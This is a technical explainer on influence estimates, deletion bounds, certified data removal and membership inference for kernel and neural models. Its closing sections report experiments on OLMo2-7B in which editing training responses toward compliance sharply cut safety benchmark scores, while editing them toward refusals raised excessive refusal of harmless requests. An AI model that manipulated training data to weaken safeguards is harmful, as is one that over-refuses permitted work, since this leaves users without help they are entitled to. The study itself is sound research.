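Deleting x_2 with λ = 0.5 moves the prediction at x from 0.525 to 0.533, and the ball derived for general losses limits the new prediction to between 0.44 and 0.69. The table shows what happens if the refit also changes something else.

| What the refit changed | New prediction at x | Within the limits? |
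|---|---|---|
| Weight of x_2 set to 0 | 0.533 | Yes |
| The same, and λ reduced to 0.05 | 0.762 | No |
| The same, and every kernel value doubled | 0.640 | Yes |
| The same, but the solver stopped early | 0.400 | No |
| Label of x_2 changed from 0 to 10, weight still 1 | 0.775 | No |

The limits are too loose to reveal the doubled kernel, but the exact formula reveals all four faults. Where an exact formula exists, it is therefore better to test that, even if the analyst plans to use only the bound.

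**A new λ or kernel width.** Many programs choose λ by cross-validation every time they fit a model. After most deletions they will probably pick the same value from their grid, so most points in the plot lie on the diagonal and a few lie far from it. The theorem of Sivan and colleagues allows λ to change, but not the kernel width, because both fits must use the same feature vectors.

**Rescaled inputs.** Suppose a program divides each floor area by the largest one in the training data. If the largest house has 1,000 square metres and the next largest has 120, deleting the largest multiplies every other scaled area by 8.3. With the kernel xx', that has the same effect as dividing λ by 69. Deleting any other house doesn't change the scale, so the failure appears only when the largest is deleted. Standardising by the mean and standard deviation instead causes a smaller error at every deletion.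 Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* that after such normalisation, the data sets with and without the deleted point differ in more than one record.

One simple test is to compare deleting the row with setting its weight to zero after preprocessing. If the results differ and the loss is a sum, the preprocessing depends on the deleted point. (With an averaged loss, the change in penalty can also cause a difference.)

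In kernel ridge regression, changing y_i by an amount t moves the prediction at x by exactly t c(x, x_i), regardless of the residual. Relabelling an example with a residual of zero therefore usually changes predictions, even though reweighting it doesn't, so a bound for reweighting may not hold for a changed label. For other losses, we can treat a new label as one deletion and one addition, as *Quick sensitivity analysis for incremental data modification* suggests, and use a bound that covers both.

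### The extra term for early stopping

Solvers for large problems stop when the gradient is small rather than zero. Let β̂ be the coefficients where the solver stops, β* the true minimum, and u the gradient of the objective at β̂. The penalty λ‖β‖² makes the objective strongly convex with constant 2λ, and the gradient at β* is zero, so

2λ‖β̂ − β*‖² ≤ uᵀ(β̂ − β*) ≤ ‖u‖ ‖β̂ − β*‖.

Dividing by the distance gives

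‖β̂ − β*‖ ≤ ‖u‖/(2λ).

The prediction at x is therefore wrong by at most √k(x, x) ‖u‖/(2λ). If we compare two unfinished fits, we must add one such term for each.

Completing the square in the first inequality gives limits half as wide, which *Quick sensitivity analysis* derives in its own notation:

f̂(x) − zᵀu/(4λ) ± √k(x, x) ‖u‖/(4λ),

where f̂ is the unfinished model. In the table's fourth row, the solver stopped with a coefficient of 0.5 for x_1, although the exact value is 0.667. The gradient has length 0.5 there, and the limits on the finished prediction are 0.35 and 0.85. Since these overlap the range from 0.44 to 0.69, early stopping can explain the apparent violation.

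The ball for a deletion is a special case of this result, because the old model is an unfinished solution to the problem without example i. The gradient of the new objective at the old model is u = −g_i z_i, where g_i is the slope of the deleted loss, so the ball's diameter, ‖u‖/(2λ), equals |α_i| √k(x_i, x_i).

Whether a gradient is small enough depends on λ. With λ = 0.000001, the coefficients can be as far as 500 from the minimum even when the gradient has length 0.001.

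### Failures that grow during training

Neural networks add the gap between the network and its kernel model, and this gap can widen as retraining continues. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examine five assumptions behind influence estimates:

- the loss is convex;
- its Hessian is invertible;
- the path of training doesn't matter;
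- in methods that do follow the path, the effects of separate training steps simply add up;
- the final parameters respond almost linearly to a small change in weight.

They find ways around the first four. The fifth fails over time because two training runs that differ only in one example's weight can drift apart. Their upper limit on the distance between the runs grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. In experiments with BERT, a language model, and ResNet, an image classifier, the estimates predicted the effects of a limited number of further training steps but then became less accurate, even with all random choices fixed. A test on a network should therefore record the actual change at several stages of retraining. If the points start near the diagonal and then leave it, drift is a more likely cause than a coding error.

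### What a prediction interval settles

If a classifier assigns the positive class whenever f(x) is above zero, and the lower limit on the new prediction is also above zero, the class can't change. Likewise, a negative class can't change if the upper limit is below zero. The same test works for any other threshold. House C is predicted at 25.6 thousand dollars above the reference price, so the crude bound of 28 couldn't rule out a change of class. The bound based on the relative kernel is 22.4, so the new prediction must be at least 3.2, and no reweighting of house A can change the class.

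An interval that crosses the threshold doesn't show whether the class changes. The crude interval for house C and the ball's interval in the logistic example both crossed zero, but the class changed only in the logistic example.

For an undecided case, the analyst can refit the model and can often stop before the solver finishes. *Quick sensitivity analysis* recomputes the early-stopping limits as the solver runs and stops once both have the same sign. *Generalized Low-Rank Update* (Hanada, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) applies the threshold rule to logistic regression and support vector machines and refits only the undecided cases. It also covers adding and removing features.

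A practical measure of a bound's tightness is the share of test points for which it determines, without a refit, the class that the refitted model would predict. *Quick sensitivity analysis* measured this share for logistic regression on four data sets, the largest with more than eight million training examples. When 0.01 to 1 per cent of the training examples changed, the bounds determined the class of most test points.

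Intervals for single deletions also bound the leave-one-out error. Suppose the intervals show that, of 1,000 examples, 60 will be misclassified when left out and 890 will be classified correctly, with 50 undecided. The error rate must then lie between 6 and 11 per cent. If another value of λ has a leave-one-out error rate of at least 12 per cent, the analyst can reject it without refitting the model for any of the undecided examples.

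These guarantees involve no probability, so they hold for all test points at once. But each covers only the change in weights we computed it for. Intervals for single deletions don't bound the effect of deleting two training points together.

### What a small effect leaves open

A stable prediction can be wrong. If λ is 1,000 in the two-point example, the prediction at x is 0.0008, and deleting either point hardly changes it because the data have almost no influence on the model. Repeated errors can also make a prediction stable. If a data set contains five copies of the same wrong record, each copy has a leverage below 0.2, and deleting one may change little because the other four remain.

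Copies also show that an example can matter to a prediction even when deleting it has little effect. In the earlier example with two identical points, deleting one lowered the prediction from 0.8 to 0.67, but deleting both would have lowered it to zero. An example with a large effect may still be a poor explanation, since the most influential examples are often outliers or mislabelled.

### Whether anyone could detect the example

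Leaving a model unchanged does not hide a record that a person has asked a company to remove, even if a bound shows that removal would change every prediction by less than 0.001. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a linear regression in which each training example has a feature that no other example uses. With a penalty on the coefficients, that feature's coefficient is zero unless the example was in the training data. Anyone who sees a nonzero coefficient, even 0.000001, therefore knows that the example was there.

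When training is random, an observer has to distinguish two distributions of predictions. Ye and colleagues define leave-one-out distinguishability as the statistical distance between the predictions of models trained with and without a record. They mainly use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For a Gaussian process, let μ and v be the mean and variance of the prediction with the record, and μ₀ and v₀ those without it. For one query, the distinguishability is then

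½ [v₀/v − 1 − log(v₀/v) + (μ₀ − μ)²/v].

Kernel ridge regression gives only the means, so a bound on the change in its predictions limits only the last term. The table shows the effect of removing x_1 from the two-point example, first when x_1 has its original label of 1 and then when it has a label of 0, which the other point predicts perfectly.

| Label of x_1 | Query | Change in mean | Distinguishability |
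|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0.525 | 0.31 |
| 1 | x_1 | 0.625 | 0.97 |
| 0 | x | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0 | x_1 | 0 | 0.34 |

When the label is 0, removing x_1 doesn't change the average prediction anywhere, but it increases the model's uncertainty near x_1. An observer who sees many random predictions there can notice the wider spread.

Ye and colleagues found the same problem on image data. They used Gaussian processes fitted to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to simulate membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a record was in the training set. Some records, especially images made of random pixels, were easy to detect even though they barely changed the average prediction. The divergence tracked the attacks' success more consistently than the change in the average did.

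In most of the experiments, querying the model at the removed record leaked the most information. A company that checked only a standard test set could therefore miss the query that reveals the record. The average prediction can still move most at a different point, as it did earlier at the test point with a relative kernel of 1.04.

Guo and colleagues' guarantee does concern detection. For every set of possible models, they require the probability that the model falls in that set after removal to be between e^(−ε) and e^ε times the probability after training without the record. With ε = 0.1, the two probabilities differ by at most about 11 per cent. For logistic regression, they update the model with a Newton step and bound the gradient that remains, which is zero only at the exact refit. The direction of even a small remaining gradient can reveal the record, so they add a random linear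 term to the training loss, large enough to mask the gradient. The worst-case remaining gradient grows in proportion to the number of removals, so the random term eventually becomes too small to guarantee masking. For least squares, the Newton step is exact and the updated model needs no random term.

### Whether the scores themselves are stable

The bounds so far limit how much reweighting can change a prediction. An analyst who ranks examples by influence may also worry that a slightly different data set would have produced a different ranking. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, compute an interval for each influence score that is meant to contain the score under every training distribution within a distance ε of the observed one. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the data must move to turn one distribution into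 the other.

For convex models, the bound is based on how a score responds when a data point z gets slightly more weight. If this response changes by at most L per unit of distance as z moves, then moving the training distribution by at most ε shifts the score by at most εL, apart from a remainder of order ε². The interval is therefore the score plus or minus εL. Deleting one of n examples moves the distribution by at most the width of the data divided by n, so setting ε to that value covers any single deletion if the remainder is negligible.

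For deep networks, the idea is applied to a simplified TRAK score, φᵀQ⁻¹φ_i. Here φ and φ_i are the gradient features of the test and training examples, and Q is the average of φ_jφ_jᵀ over the training set plus a small penalty. Measuring movement by ordinary distance between features works badly because the training data barely vary in some directions. Q has tiny eigenvalues in those directions, so Q⁻¹ turns a small movement into a very large change in score. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue of Q was 271,000 times the smallest.

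Li and colleagues therefore measure the distance between two examples as √((φ − φ')ᵀQ⁻¹(φ − φ')), which counts a step in a low-variance direction as a long one. The limit L then becomes

2 √(s(x) s(x_i) s_max), where s(x) = φᵀQ⁻¹φ

and s_max is the largest value of s in the training set. Since Q is an average, s(x_i) is n times the leverage of example i. High-leverage examples therefore get wide intervals.

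| Distance | L | Pairs with a certified order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.1 million | 0% |
| Based on Q⁻¹ | 1.01 million | 68.7% |

The order of two scores counts as certified if their intervals don't overlap. Some of the improvement in the table comes from the intervals covering fewer shifts. Changing the distance also changes which distributions lie within ε, and the new distance excludes many of the shifts that made the ordinary intervals so wide.

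The intervals are also "certified" only in a limited sense. They leave out the remainder of order ε², and the method caps s(x) at twice s_max for unusual test points. Li and colleagues call the cap conservative, but it narrows the intervals where the uncapped formula gives wide ones. Their experiment trained only the network's last layer, with 5,130 parameters, so it doesn't cover features that change during training. The intervals concern the score rather than the effect of retraining, so even a perfectly stable score could mispredict a refit.

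### Influential examples compared with random ones

An influence ranking would be most useful if reweighting the top-ranked examples had a larger effect than reweighting others. Luo and colleagues, whose deletions and doublings had the unstable effects described earlier, also made the same changes to randomly chosen examples, with the training order fixed. Reweighting the influential examples did not reliably have a larger effect than reweighting random ones. Larger groups and larger weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

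They also rewrote the responses in the same examples while leaving the instructions alone. In one experiment, the target behaviour was refusing harmful requests. The table gives results for OLMo2-7B on two safety benchmarks, where higher scores mean a safer model. Without intervention, the model scored 0.792 on WildJailbreak and 0.841 on HarmBench.

| Intervention | WildJailbreak, influential | WildJailbreak, random | HarmBench, influential | HarmBench, random |
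|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double examples that should help | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Delete examples that should harm | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite helpful examples as refusals | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite helpful examples as compliance | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Both kinds of reweighting should have raised the scores, but all four results for influential examples were below the original model's. Rewriting moved the scores in the intended direction. Selecting examples by influence didn't always matter, because rewriting random examples as compliance did almost as much damage on WildJailbreak as rewriting influential ones. Rewriting the helpful examples as refusals also made the model refuse more harmless requests, and its score on XSTest, which tests for excessive refusal, fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

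Selecting examples by influence had a clearer advantage when the gowas to make the model decline unanswerable questions. OLMo2-7B originally declined 47 per cent of them. Rewriting random examples as refusals raised this to 50 per cent, and rewriting the examples with the most negative influence raised it to 63 per cent. In a comparison of selection methods on a smaller model, influence had the largest lasting effect, and most of the other methods had effects much closer to that of random selection.

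Kernel ridge regression suggests a reason for the difference. Reweighting an example has little effect if its residual is small, unless the example has high leverage and is deleted, but the effect of a new label doesn't depend on how well the model fitted the old one. In the two-point example, doubling the weight of x_1 moves the prediction by 0.121, while changing its label from 1 to −1 moves it by 1.05. Language models differ greatly from kernel ridge regression, so this is only an analogy. But even in the kernel model, a bound on reweighting gives no protection against someone who can edit the labels.
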